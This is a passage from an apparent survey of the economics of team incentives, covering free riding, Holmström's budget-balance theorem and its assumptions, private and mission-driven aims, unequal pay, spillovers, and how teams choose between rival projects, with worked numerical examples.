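The theorem also doesn't specify how large the shortfall must be. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, objected to what he called a "well established belief" that partnerships can't be efficient. Although full efficiency is out of reach, he showed that partners who share their whole output can come as close to it as they like if they sometimes choose their efforts at random and can bear large enough fines.

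Alchian and Demsetz, and later Holmström, explained why firms separate owners from workers partly by arguing that workers who share all the output can't be efficient. Legros argued that if such workers can be almost efficient, the separation must have another explanation. He also pointed out that sharing is common, citing a 1987 estimate that 22 million American employees, a fifth of the labour force, took part in profit-sharing plans. These figures don't contradict the theorem, since an imperfect arrangement can survive if the alternatives are no better. They also don't show that real partnerships use random efforts and heavy fines. Most profit-sharing plans also leave part of the profit with the owners, so the workers' shares needn't add up to the whole output.

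### Which assumptions the proof needs

Some of the conditions only simplify the proof. Border assumes that returns to effort never increase, but uses this mainly to ensure that a little more effort still raises output at the efficient point. Miller assumes that directly and doesn't need diminishing returns or rising costs. The other conditions matter more, and without any one of them an identifiable step of the proof fails.

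**The theorem applies only to teams with more than one member.** A person working alone receives the whole of the last dollar, and n times d equals d when n is 1, so there is no contradiction.

The theorem requires the budget to balance at every level of output, not only at the efficient one. Suppose that each of two members receives the entire output minus a fixed fee of $100. At the efficient output of $200, each gets $100 and the budget balances. If output falls to $199, each gets $99. Each member bears the full $1 loss and so has the right incentive, but together they receive only $198, and someone outside the team has to take the remaining dollar. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) makes the same point about firms, which can bring about efficient effort with simple linear contracts if they can collect fixed payments from their workers.

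Holmström's proof assumes that pay depends only on output, so payments are the same no matter who cut back on effort. Miller found that a team of three or more can avoid the theorem's result if one member sees what one other member does and reports it. In a team of two, such a report doesn't help, because any money the observed member forfeits goes to the observer, who could cut back and blame the colleague.

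The members' losses of pay sum to d dollars, and the proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so that a dollar lost is equally bad for everyone. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that this step fails if members dislike risk. After a fall in output, the rule can set pay by a lottery in which some members lose heavily and others gain. Payments still sum to the output, but each member would rather lose the lottery's average loss for certain than face the lottery. If members dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, a balanced rule can then support efficient effort. Rasmusen warned that this result might mislead readers, because in most models of hidden effort risk aversion makes efficiency harder to achieve. A lottery changes nothing for members who care only about average pay, since average payments still sum to the output.

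**Smooth output and costs.** Each member's gain is nearly equal to d because output and costs are smooth. Suppose two people together produce 100 times the smaller of their efforts, and each person's cost is 50 times the square of their own effort, as before. The efficient effort is 1/2 each. At that point, further effort costs each person 50 per unit, and producing more takes effort from both. Each therefore bears only half the cost of the last unit of output, and half of that unit is enough to cover it. Equal shares make the efficient efforts an equilibrium, although any lower effort that both people match is also an equilibrium.

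Legros and Matthews found that a balanced rule can also achieve efficiency in most teams whose members choose from a short list of efforts instead of a continuous range. For the two people who either work at a cost of 30 or stay at home, no balanced rule gets both to work when each adds 50. If one adds 51 instead, the designer can tell from the output who stayed at home, and the rule can make that person pay the other. This solution is fragile because it requires a designer who knows everyone's contribution to the dollar and output that never varies by chance.

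**Efficient effort between the limits.** A member whose efficient effort is zero can't cut back, so can't have caused a fall in output. That member can safely receive whatever the others forfeit. Legros extended this idea to any team in which, for every possible lapse, at least one member couldn't have caused it. His example is a manager who takes no part in production.

The proof can also fail when effort has an upper limit. Suppose effort cannot exceed 1, and each unit adds 100 to output and costs the member who makes it 40. Two members who split output equally each receive 50 for every unit of their own effort, so both work at the limit, which is the efficient level. The proof fails here because each member would save only 40 cents for every dollar of output lost by working less, and the two savings add up to less than a dollar.

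The theorem assumes that chance does not affect output. Chance can make efficient effort easier to support if members' lapses affect the results differently. In a restaurant, a slow waiter might reduce the takings a little every night, while a careless cook might occasionally reduce them a lot. The takings then give some evidence of who was at fault. *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1998) reviews conditions under which this evidence is good enough for a balanced rule to bring about efficient effort.

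Randomness in output doesn't solve the problem when there are too few possible results to distinguish one member's lapse from another's. Suppose that a project is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if both members work, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does, and working costs each member 30. It is efficient for both to work. Since a member who stops working lowers the chance of success by 0.4, each needs to stand to lose at least 75 from failure to have enough reason to work. Together they would have to lose 150, but failure reduces the output they share by only 100.

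## What changes when members want different things

In the equal-shares example, a member who cuts back gains only rest. Many people have better uses for their time, such as a side project or a second client, and these can be worth far more to one member than to another. Some members may not even want what the team produces.

### Two members with private aims

Anna and Ben each have one unit of time, and each can add 100 to joint output by spending it on the team's project. Anna could instead spend hers on a private goal worth 30 to her, and Ben could spend his on one worth 60 to him. It is efficient for both to work on the project, which then yields 200.

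Under equal shares, Anna works on the project but Ben pursues his private aim. Working on the project brings each of them 50, which is more than the 30 Anna would get from her private aim but less than the 60 Ben gets from his. Without Ben's work, output falls to 100, and the total value, including Ben's 60, is 160. Anna ends up with 50 and Ben with 110.

If Anna receives 35 per cent of the output and Ben 65 per cent, working brings her 35 and him 65, so both stay and the total is 200. Anna gains from accepting a smaller share, because 35 per cent of 200 is 70, and Ben gets 130. Both also stay under any other split that gives Anna at least 30 per cent and Ben at least 60 per cent.

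Suppose Anna's private aim is also worth 60. The two gains from withdrawing sum to 120, but the team loses only 100 when one member withdraws, so no balanced rule can keep both. Under equal shares, both withdraw. If the split is 35 for Anna and 65 for Ben, Ben stays, and both are better off than under equal shares. Anna gets 95, with 60 from her private aim and 35 from Ben's work, and Ben gets 65. Ben might well object, since he does all the team's work and ends up with less.

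| Private aims of Anna and Ben | Shares of output | Who works on the project | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 60 | 50% and 50% | Anna | 160 |
| 30 and 60 | 35% and 65% | Both | 200 |
| 60 and 60 | 50% and 50% | Neither | 120 |
| 60 and 60 | 35% and 65% | Ben | 160 |

The sum of the private aims determines whether a balanced rule can keep both members, and the gap between them determines how unequal the shares must be. Two members with private aims worth 45 each would both stay under equal shares. With aims worth 5 and 85, which have the same sum, one of them would need at least 85 per cent of the output. The gap is therefore harmless if the designer knows about it and can pay people unequally. It does harm in a team that insists on equal shares, or in one where the designer can't tell whose private aim is worth more. (Anna has an obvious reason to exaggerate hers.)

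### A member who dislikes the output

Ben might also dislike what the team makes, like a chemist who thinks the product is harmful. Suppose that every 100 of output distresses him as much as losing 20 would, whoever produced it, and that the private aims are again worth 30 to Anna and 60 to Ben. Ben now gains 80 by leaving the project, 60 from his private aim and 20 from avoided distress. Adding Anna's 30 makes 110, so no balanced rule can keep both of them.

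It would still be efficient for both to work. Each contribution is worth 80 after allowing for Ben's distress, which is more than either private aim is worth. If his distress were above 40, it would be efficient for Ben to do something else, and the team would have no reason to keep him.

A free rider is glad when colleagues work hard, but Ben may not be. If his share of the output is below 20 per cent, he loses every time Anna contributes, so he has a reason to obstruct her as well as to stop working. A larger share would at least give him a stake in her success.

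### Why the example does not contradict Holmström's theorem

The split can keep both Anna and Ben working because Anna gives up 30 cents of private value for each dollar she adds to output and Ben gives up 60 cents, so 90 cents of each dollar is enough for both. Holmström's theorem seems to rule this out, but its proof can fail when effort is at its upper limit, and both are working full time.

This would still be true if they could divide their time, provided that half the time on a private aim was worth half as much. In practice, the first few hours on a favourite project are probably worth more than the last few. Suppose Ben gets 120t − 60t² from spending a fraction t of his time on his private aim. Spending all his time on it is still worth 60 to him, but the first moments are worth 120 per unit of time, which is more than the 100 they would add to output. It is now efficient for Ben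 to spend a sixth of his time on his private aim, because after that, extra time on it is worth less than 100 per unit.

At that point the theorem's conclusion holds again. Ben will limit his private aim to a sixth of his time only if he receives all of the last dollar of output, but Anna still needs 30 cents of it. The resulting loss can still be small. With shares of 35 and 65 per cent, Ben spends almost half his time on his private aim, yet the total value is about 197 out of a possible 202.

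### Why a tiny profit share is sometimes enough

In the profit-sharing plan that Groves studied, each employee received αx + A, where x is the output, α is the employee's share of it, and A is a fixed salary. Any positive share was enough to make employees want higher output, because they cared only about their pay.

A private aim undoes this. If a decision also brings the member a private benefit b, the member wants αx + b to be as large as possible, which is the same as wanting

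x + b/α

to be as large as possible. The smaller the share, the more the private benefit counts in comparison with output. Ben's 60 counts as 120 when he has half the output, which is why he leaves. It counts as only 92 when he has 65 per cent. To a member with a one per cent share, a private benefit of two dollars outweighs 100 dollars of output. Effort works the same way, since its cost is a private benefit with a minus sign.

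Private benefits count at their true value only when α is 1. Groves could have given every employee a share of 1, because he did not require the payments to sum to any particular part of the payoff. Members who divide only what they produce cannot each receive a share of 1.

### Members who value the output unequally

People sometimes work for a common result without pay because they want the result itself. The economist Mancur Olson argued that whoever wants it most then tends to do most of the work, while the others benefit for free. In *collective action*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Olson (2008) called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

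Suppose two departments share a machine, which a technician maintains for 30 an hour. After Q hours of maintenance, a further hour is worth 100 − 10Q to the larger department and half as much to the smaller one. The larger department will pay for 7 hours, since a further hour would then be worth the 30 it costs. The smaller department benefits from all 7 hours without paying, and another hour would be worth only 15 to it, so it buys none. Together, the departments would do best with 8 hours.

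The difference between the departments helps here, although the larger one might disagree. If both valued maintenance equally and their combined valuation were unchanged, each would value a further hour at 75 − 7.5Q, and they would stop at 6 hours.

Olson acknowledged that the result is less extreme after accounting for how the spending affects each party's income and for benefits that only the contributor enjoys. He still saw larger parties bearing a disproportionate burden in military alliances, cartels and metropolitan areas. He also thought that small groups, given time, could bargain their way to the best amount, and two departments in one building should be able to.

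*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out a general model in which each person divides their wealth between private spending and contributions to a good that everyone enjoys. Under weak assumptions there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, and moving a little wealth from one contributor to another doesn't change the total contribution. If ten dollars moves, the person who lost it gives ten dollars less and the person who gained it gives ten dollars more, so everyone has the same private spending and the same common good.

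A larger transfer can change who contributes, and then the total changes too. Consider two people who each have 90 and whose satisfaction is their private spending multiplied by the size of the common good. Each contributes 30, so the common good is 60. After a transfer of 10, they have 100 and 80 and contribute 40 and 20, so the common good is still 60. After a transfer of 60 instead, they have 150 and 30. The richer person then contributes 75 and the poorer nothing, which raises the common good to 75, closer to the efficient level of 90. This fits a theorem from the 1986 paper, quoted in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023), that equalising wealth among people with the same tastes never increases the total contribution.

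The poorer person's satisfaction still falls from 3,600 to 2,250, because the larger common good doesn't make up for the loss of wealth.

Inequality raises the total in these examples because one person's contribution can replace another's for the same effort. When each further hour of work is harder than the last, leaving most of the work to one person is wasteful. This is why an uneven split lowered the surplus in the equal-shares example.

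### Work that the reward leaves out

Whether an aim counts as private depends partly on what the designer measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. A school may value curiosity as much as its teachers do, but if it pays for test scores, a teacher who spends an afternoon on a question outside the syllabus loses money.

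Sharing the bonus among the whole staff would not solve this, because the bonus would still depend on the same scores. Sharing it would weaken each teacher's incentive to raise them, which might be an advantage if the tests leave out a lot. In the same way, a lower commission can be best for a salesperson whose effect on the firm's reputation is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the similar case of workers who neglect shared machines when they earn a piece rate, a fixed payment for each item they produce.

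They also pointed out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. No balanced rule could keep both Anna and Ben when their private aims were worth 60 each. If the employer forbids private projects during working hours, and each can then gain only 40 by withdrawing, equal shares keep both. Such restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure. In their model, a salesperson on commission should have more freedom to attend to personal business at work than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to the job. The model also predicts that people who work at home will rely more on performance pay.

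Another of their remedies is to create differences between members on purpose. When two workers divide many small tasks, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, even if the workers are identical. The employer can then tie pay closely to results in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. In a school, this would mean separate teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking. This is only possible when the work can be separated, which is less likely in a closely knit team.

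### Members who care about the mission

Members may have aims that coincide with the team's, as when a doctor wants patients to recover. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled one employer and one worker who may care about the employer's mission. The worker's effort, e, is the probability that a project succeeds. The worker receives a bonus, b, if it does, and also values success at θ for its own sake. With a suitable choice of units, the worker chooses

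e = b + θ,

so motivation replaces the bonus one for one.

Suppose success is worth 60 to the employer and θ to the worker, effort e costs the worker 50e², and the worker has no good offers elsewhere. The employer's best bonus is (60 − θ)/2. An indifferent worker, with θ = 0, gets a bonus of 30 and succeeds with probability 0.3. A worker who values success at 20 gets a bonus of only 20 but succeeds with probability 0.4. Before any fixed wage, the employer earns an average of 9 from the indifferent worker and 16 from the motivated one. If the worker values success more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero.

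Motivation has a further advantage in a team, because all the members can value the same success, while each dollar of output can be paid out only once. Suppose Anna and Ben again have private aims worth 60 each, but each also values every 100 of output at 15 on top of their pay. Under equal shares, working now brings each of them 65, made up of 50 in pay and 15 from valuing the output, so both stay and neither has to give up any pay.

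Motivated people can still want different things. Doctors may disagree about how to treat a patient, and two equally committed teachers may want different curriculums. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker who shares the employer's mission works harder for a smaller bonus than one who prefers another mission. It may therefore be better to have several schools, each with staff who agree on its approach, than one school for everyone. Differences in aims between organisations are then useful, because people can choose to work where they share the mission. The drawback is that well-matched staff will resist a change of mission, and those in a public agency can lose motivation when a new government imposes one.

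Matching is harder when an employer can't see who is motivated. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, modelled firms that each employ two workers and produce output only if both work. Motivated workers always work, but selfish ones work only for a bonus large enough to make up for their effort. In this model, firms can't separate the two types by offering a choice of contracts, so each firm pays a bonus either to both workers or to neither.

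Suppose a team of two produces output worth 100 only if both members work hard, and a selfish worker needs a bonus of 10 to do so. Paying both workers the bonus guarantees the output and leaves the firm 80 before fixed wages. If half of all workers are motivated, a firm that pays no bonuses gets two motivated workers a quarter of the time and earns 25 on average. If nine tenths are motivated, it earns 81 on average, so bonuses are no longer worth paying. A firm with more valuable output would still pay them, even though motivated workers in the model find bonuses demoralising.

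Hidden motivation can also be a reason for choosing team pay. *Pay for Performance with Motivated Employees* (Cerrone and Manna, 2018) models an employer who can see two workers' efforts but not how much each cares about the project. If the employer could see that too, it would ask both for the same effort and pay the motivated one less. Motivated workers therefore have a reason to pretend to be selfish, and the employer must pay them extra not to. It can reduce this extra payment by making each worker's terms depend on the contract the other chooses. The employer then earns more than with individual contracts, but motivated workers would prefer individual ones. The result might reverse if workers dislike risk, because they would want compensation for depending on a colleague whose motivation they don't know.

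### Unequal pay for identical members

Anna and Ben needed different shares because their private aims differed. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that an employer may do best to pay even identical members unequally, because each member's willingness to work can depend on what they expect the others to do.

Winter's (2024) lecture slides on the model give an example with three members. Each has one task, and the project succeeds only if all three tasks are completed. A member who works, at a cost of 1, is certain to complete their task, while one who shirks completes it with probability 1/2. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays bonuses if it does.

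If two colleagues are working, a member who also works raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 is enough. If only one colleague is working, the chance rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the bonus must be 4. If neither is working, it rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the bonus must be 8. With bonuses of 2 for everyone, there is therefore one equilibrium in which all three work and another in which nobody does.

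To rule out the bad equilibrium, the employer can promise 8 to one member, who will then work whatever the others do. A second member, who knows this, needs only 4, and the third, who knows that both will work, needs only 2. The total is 14. Equal bonuses that ruled out the bad equilibrium would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total. (At exactly these amounts the members are indifferent, so the employer would add a cent or two.)

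Winter proved that the cheapest set of bonuses pays each member a different amount if and only if each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Tiny differences between people can then decide who gets the high pay. When three members' costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, their bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2. Someone who saw only the pay might think the best-paid member was four times as good as the worst-paid.

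The case for unequal pay is weaker if the members can talk and act together. Winter found that equal bonuses of 2 are then enough, since all three prefer the equilibrium in which everyone works. A small team that meets every day can probably coordinate in this way, but people in separate departments who hardly know one another may not.

Winter's result concerns work in which one member's effort makes the others' effort more worthwhile. Yildirim found that unequal pay can also be cheapest when members can stand in for one another, as when several scientists are looking for a single breakthrough. Each is tempted to wait for the others to find it, so the employer must pay them enough not to. Someone who does most of the work has less to gain by waiting for colleagues, so it can be cheaper to have one highly paid leader and several less active followers. This is more likely in small teams and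 among patient people, who mind waiting less. It also requires that effort doesn't become much more burdensome as a person does more of it, since otherwise the leader's extra work would be too expensive for the employer.

### Spillovers between members

One member's extra effort can change how much the others want to do. If a programmer writes better testing tools, colleagues get more done in an hour and may choose to work longer. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, worked out how an employer who sees only the team's results should divide incentive pay in such a team. At the best contract, the product

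productivity × centrality × marginal utility of money

is the same for all members who receive any incentive pay for a given result. Productivity is how much a member's own extra effort adds to the team's performance. Centrality measures the full effect of encouraging that member, including the changes in everyone else's effort that follow. Marginal utility is how much the member values another dollar.

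Suppose a toolmaker and a colleague value money equally, and extra effort gets harder for both at the same rate. An extra unit of the colleague's effort adds 10 to performance and affects nobody else. An extra unit of the toolmaker's effort adds only 8 directly, but it leads others to do work that adds another 6, for a total of 14. Multiplying each member's direct effect by their total effect gives 10 × 10 = 100 for the colleague and 8 × 14 = 112 for the toolmaker, so the employer should move some pay to the toolmaker. The total is multiplied by the direct effect because members respond more strongly to a bonus when their own effort does more to earn it. Moving pay changes efforts and spillovers, and the employer should continue until the two products are equal.

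An employer who ignores strong spillovers can lose most of the possible profit, as Dasaratha and colleagues show in a numerical example. But they warn that when a team has large spillovers and is nearly split into separate groups, a small error in measuring the spillovers can change which group seems to deserve the stronger incentives.

Dasaratha and colleagues also found that strong complementarity across a whole team favours more equal pay, which seems to contradict Winter's result. But their model assumes that members settle on the equilibrium the employer prefers, while Winter's employer sets pay to rule out every equilibrium in which someone shirks. Whether complementarity is a reason for equal or unequal pay therefore depends on how confident the employer is that members will trust one another to work.

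Spillovers can also arise when each person's output is separate, because people may work harder beside a hard-working colleague. Claveria Mayol (2024) found in *Moral Hazard with Network Effects* that an employer should in this case give stronger incentives to members who influence many others. If the employer can decide where people sit, it should put those who find effort easiest in the most influential places. A team with varied members gains from this because those who find effort easy benefit everybody nearby.

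### Goodwill and hostility between members

Goodwill has much the same effect as a shared mission. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a private aim worth 60 and split the output equally, so a member who works adds 50 to their own pay and 50 to the other's. Both will work if each values a dollar for the other at 20 cents or more. Hostility has the opposite effect. Suppose Anna's private aim is worth 30 and her share is 35 per cent, while Ben's aim is worth 60 and his share is 65 per cent. Anna leaves the project if she minds each dollar Ben receives as much as losing 8 cents of her own.

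Ray and Weretka (2024), in *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences*, found that an employer who can measure each person's results can profit from either friendship or rivalry between workers. It should pay friends for one another's success and rivals for outdoing each other. Suppose two workers each have a separate task with the same odds and cost as the project discussed earlier. Each task succeeds with probability 0.8 if its worker works and 0.6 if they shirk, and working costs them 10. If neither cares about the other, each again needs a bonus of 50 for success, or 40 on average.

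If the two workers are friends, and each values a dollar for the other at 25 cents, the employer can offer each a bonus of 50, paid only if both succeed. Anyone who shirks then risks a friend's bonus as well as their own, and the average payment falls to 32. If they are rivals, and each dislikes the other gaining a dollar as much as losing 25 cents, the employer can offer 125 to a worker who succeeds while the other fails. Shirking then makes the rival more likely to win the bonus, and the average payment is only 20.

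If two friends are offered a joint bonus and one shirks, the bonus is less likely to be paid, so the other has less reason to work and both may end up shirking. To rule this out in the example, the employer would have to raise the joint bonus to about 67, at an average cost of almost 43, which is more than it would cost to ignore the friendship. Rivals don't present this problem because each will work whatever the other does. Ray and Weretka conclude that an employer who has to exclude bad equilibria may prefer a hostile team to a friendly one.

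That conclusion concerns only the employer's profit, and the workers in the model can do nothing worse than shirk, whereas real rivals can sabotage each other. Ray and Weretka also found that members with strong feelings, friendly or hostile, can work for pay that doesn't make up for their effort, to protect their friends or to deny their rivals a prize.

In larger teams, goodwill between members affects the best contract much more than hostility does. In the paper's example of a 20-member team, each member values a colleague's wellbeing at about 4 per cent of their own. Each colleague's output should then affect a member's pay 14 per cent as much as the member's own output does. If members are instead hostile to the same degree, the figure is below 2.3 per cent.

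The model assumes that all members feel the same about one another, which is unlikely in a team with both friends and enemies. Claveria Mayol's evidence that colleagues affect one another's productivity includes a study of Kenyan flower packers from different ethnic groups. Pay may also change how members feel about one another. Ray and Weretka suggest that joint rewards could breed resentment, since members who receive little may blame colleagues for shirking.

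## Teams whose members disagree about which project to pursue

A team reward gives members a reason to finish a project, but little reason to care which one if every project they might finish earns about the same reward. Members who favour different projects can then all work hard without producing what would be best for the team.

### Full effort on the wrong product

Suppose Anna and Ben can build one of two products. Either one takes both of them, at a cost of 40 each. The plain product would bring in 200 and the elegant one 150, but Anna would enjoy building the elegant one, and this is worth 30 to her. On a fixed salary, neither would build anything. Under equal shares, both are willing to work on either product:

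| Product | Anna's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Elegant | 65 | 35 | 100 |

If Anna leads the team, she chooses the elegant product, which is the wrong one. The reward still gets both members to do all the work that product needs.

A larger bonus for finishing wouldn't change her mind, because an extra 50 for each member would raise her gain from either product by 50. She would still choose the elegant product, because the plain one pays her only 25 more, which is less than the 30 she gets from its rival's elegance. A share of more than 60 per cent of the output would change her choice.

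Ben could also pay Anna to accept the plain product. He gains 25 from the switch and she loses 5, so a payment of 15 would leave both better off. Alternatively, the employer could let Ben choose, and he would pick the plain product. But if Anna's enjoyment were worth 60, the elegant product would be better, with a total of 130, and Ben would still choose the plain one. Letting one member decide therefore helps only if that member prefers the better product. If the members can pay each other and know each other's gains, they will end up with the better product whoever decides.

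### When members develop rival proposals

Anna and Ben could compare the two products before starting work, but teams often have no options to compare until someone develops or finds them, as with prototypes, technical standards or job candidates. *The Politics of Compromise* (Bonatti and Rantakari, 2016) models this case, and a 2013 draft works out several rules for choosing between the resulting options.

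In the model, each of two members picks a project from a scale. The project at each end is one member's favourite and worthless to the other. Projects in between have a larger total value. Each member then works on their own project, and more effort makes an early breakthrough more likely. The team can adopt only one finished project and can't merge two. Nobody can write a project's features into a contract, and the members don't pay each other.

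Suppose a member's favourite project is worth 100 to that member. Let v be what a project is worth to its developer and w what it is worth to the other member, with v² + w² = 100², a curve that Bonatti and Rantakari use in their illustrations. A developer who accepts a project worth 99 instead of 100 then raises its value to the other member from 0 to about 14. Effort a reduces a member's payoff by ca²/2 a year, with c = 100, and produces breakthroughs at an average rate of a per year. Members discount the future at a yearly rate r of 0.1.

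If both members choose equally selfish projects and the team adopts whichever is finished first, each makes the effort

a = [v − w − cr + √((v − w − cr)² + 6crv)] / 3c.

| Value to developer and to the other | Effort of each | Efficient effort | Average wait | Net value to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 9 months | 30.4 |
| 85 and 53 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 18 months | 52.6 |
| 79 and 61 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 23 months | 53.3 |
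| 71 and 71 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 32 months | 52.1 |

Members who each develop their favourite project are in a race, because each loses everything if the other finishes first. They work more than twice as hard as they should, for a project with a low total value. If they compromise fully, each is almost as happy for the other to finish as to finish first, so both free ride and the project takes nearly three years. The best pair of projects is 79 and 61. With these, members compromise a good deal but still gain something by finishing first.

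### Choosing between finished proposals

Members develop more or less selfish projects depending on how they expect the team to choose between them. If the team leaves the decision to an impartial arbiter who wants the largest total value, and the arbiter can adopt any finished project at any time, both members develop their favourites, which is the worst outcome in the table.

Suppose one member's project is ready and the arbiter considers waiting for the other's. The second member knows that their project needs to be only slightly better overall to win, so they will improve it by just that much and otherwise design it to favour themselves as much as possible. Such a small improvement isn't worth the wait, so the arbiter adopts the first project, however much it favours the member who designed it. Both members foresee this, so neither has a reason to compromise.

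An arbiter does less harm if they step in only when both projects are finished and the members can't agree. The member who sees the first proposal can then refuse it and develop an alternative. Suppose the proposal is worth 85 to its developer and 53 to the other member. The other member could develop a project with these values reversed, but the extra work and delay would reduce its value to them from 85 to 53, so they accept the first proposal. The second row of the table shows this result. Members still compromise too little, although the remaining loss in this example is small.

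The first proposal will be more of a compromise if the team favours the later one. If the second developer always wins, a member who refuses the first proposal can develop their own favourite, worth 100 to them. After effort and delay, that option is worth 64, so the first proposal has to give them at least 64. This is slightly more than the ideal 61, and the team can correct it by making refusal less attractive. It could make the second developer wait about five months before carrying out a counterproposal, or set a deadline of about five and a half years for developing one and abandon both projects if the deadline passes. Under either rule, the first developer offers 61 and the other member accepts at once. The rule should favour later proposals more when effort is more burdensome and members are more impatient, because refusing is then a weaker threat.

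The deadline works only if members believe the team will enforce it. They may doubt this because, once it has passed, both would be better off adopting the first project than abandoning everything. A hiring committee may find it easier to believe that a deadline will be enforced if the university takes the post away from any department that vetoes a candidate and can't find another in time.

A consensus requirement gives each member a veto, so if both projects are finished, each member can hold out until the other gives in. The result depends on what they expect to happen then. If they expect a long fight, a counterproposal takes work to develop and is worth no more than giving in straight away. Members therefore accept whatever is proposed first, and both develop their favourites. If they expect the first proposer to give in quickly, the threat of a counterproposal is strong and they compromise,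 perhaps too much. A consensus rule can thus produce any row of the table, from the worst to the best. Since members accept the first proposal in either case, they never learn whether their expectations were right, and two teams with the same rules can go on performing very differently.

Giving one member all the authority avoids this uncertainty, but only the other member compromises. The member in charge develops their favourite project, while the other has to offer them 64. The total is higher than when either member can adopt a project alone, but lower than under the best consensus.

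Bonatti and Rantakari's case against arbiters depends on members being able to choose what they propose. Farrell and Simcoe (2012) studied standard-setting organisations, where firms often have a vested interest in a particular technology and may have no good way to compromise. They found in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* that a neutral player who breaks deadlocks can lead to better outcomes than either a long fight or an immediate random choice, even without knowing which proposal is better.

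Side payments are also less useful here than they were for Anna and Ben. Bonatti and Rantakari argue, without fully modelling the bargaining, that a developer can win consent by giving up less if they make the project better for the other member instead of paying them. In the example, a developer who gives up 1 by moving away from their favourite project gives the other member 14. If members expected payments, they might even develop extreme projects to be paid for dropping them.

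### Why opposed interests can help

Bonatti and Rantakari found that team members can put in less effort and compromise less when they care about each other's results, for instance because the employer pays each partly for the other's success.

Suppose each member in the example gives a weight of one third to the other's payoff and two thirds to their own. Each member's favourite is now a milder project, worth 89 to its developer and 45 to the other before counting sympathy. With sympathy, the other member values it at 60. They accept it because refusing and developing their own favourite would be worth only 45. The developer therefore doesn't need to offer the 61 that a fully selfish colleague would have demanded. Each member's effort falls from 0.26 to 0.24, and their net value falls from 53.3 to 50.5.

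With weights of one half, both members want the even compromise, and net value recovers to 52.1. Partial alignment is the worst of the three cases because it weakens the threat of refusal without making members want the same project. When effort is burdensome or members are impatient, full alignment is better than full opposition.

The argument for opposed interests also depends on the team having a good rule for handling refusals. In a team that expects a long dispute, fully selfish members develop their favourites and get 30.4 each. If each member instead gives the other's payoff a weight of one third, this rises to 50.5. Farrell and Simcoe likewise found that weakening vested interests can give members more reason to improve their proposals, because it shortens the dispute. An employer who doesn't know how a team settles disputes therefore has little reason to recruit people who disagree.

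### Getting members to help with a colleague's project

In Bonatti and Rantakari's model, members can't work on each other's projects. *Fostering collaboration* (Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2025) studies members who can. Each has a fixed amount of effort to divide between the two projects, and luck affects how the projects develop. If the manager picks the better project at the end, nobody helps a colleague, because helping would only make the colleague's project more likely to be picked.

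The best rule is to let members compete at first and then commit to the first project that takes a large enough lead. The required lead shrinks as the deadline approaches. After the decision, the losing member has no reason to keep competing and helps with the chosen project. Deb and colleagues give the example of Telstar, where two teams of 50 people worked on rival software platforms until executives chose one and both teams worked on it together. The manager must keep to the choice even if later events suggest that the other project would have been better, because otherwise the losing side would have a reason to go on competing.

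This rule rewards an early lead, while Bonatti and Rantakari recommend favouring the later proposal. Favouring later proposals makes members choose less selfish projects. An early and final decision addresses a different problem, by getting members to work on a project they didn't choose.

### How ambitious the project should be

Members who agree on a project may still disagree about how much of it to do. Co-authors, for example, may disagree about whether to write a larger paper for a leading general journal or a smaller one for a specialist journal. *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision* (Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert, 2019) models two people who contribute over time to one project and are rewarded when it is complete. A larger project needs more work and brings larger rewards. *Projects and Team Dynamics* (Georgiadis, 2014) had shown that members work harder as such a project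 nears completion, because the reward is closer.

In the model, two identical members working together both want a project three times as large as either would choose alone for the same personal reward, because each expects the other to do part of the work. Neither has a reason to change their mind about the project's size as the work progresses.

Team members disagree about project size when some find the work easier than others, relative to their stake in the result. The member who finds it easier wants the smaller project, because they end up doing so much more of the work that their total burden is higher in proportion to their stake. Their share of the work also grows as the project advances, so they want to stop earlier and earlier, while their colleague wants to add more and more.

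If the members can make a binding agreement, whoever has the right to decide sets the project's size to their own preference at the start. Under a consensus rule, the size falls between the two members' preferences. Without a binding agreement, the right to decide is less useful to the member who finds the work harder. That member may want to continue, but would rather finish the project than carry on alone once their colleague stops working. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be why large contributors seem to dominate many international agreements that formally require unanimity.

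The project size with the greatest total value also lies between the sizes the two members want. If the member who finds the work easier has full control, they make the project too small, so it can be better to require consensus or let the other member decide. If the members can agree on both the size and a side payment at the start, they choose the size with the greatest total value, whoever has the right to decide, although both still free ride on effort. Unlike in the case of rival proposals, they settle the payment before anyone has developed something to bargain with.

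### Bad news that members keep to themselves

A team can also pursue the wrong project when its members share a goal. Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2016), in *Project selection and execution in teams*, study such teams when members may each have private evidence about which project is better. A member who reveals bad news about a project helps the team choose, but may also discourage a colleague whose work they benefit from.

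Suppose two co-authors share equally a success worth 100, and working costs each of them 8. There are two possible projects, A and B, and conditions are equally likely to favour either:

| Chance of success | Neither works | One works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
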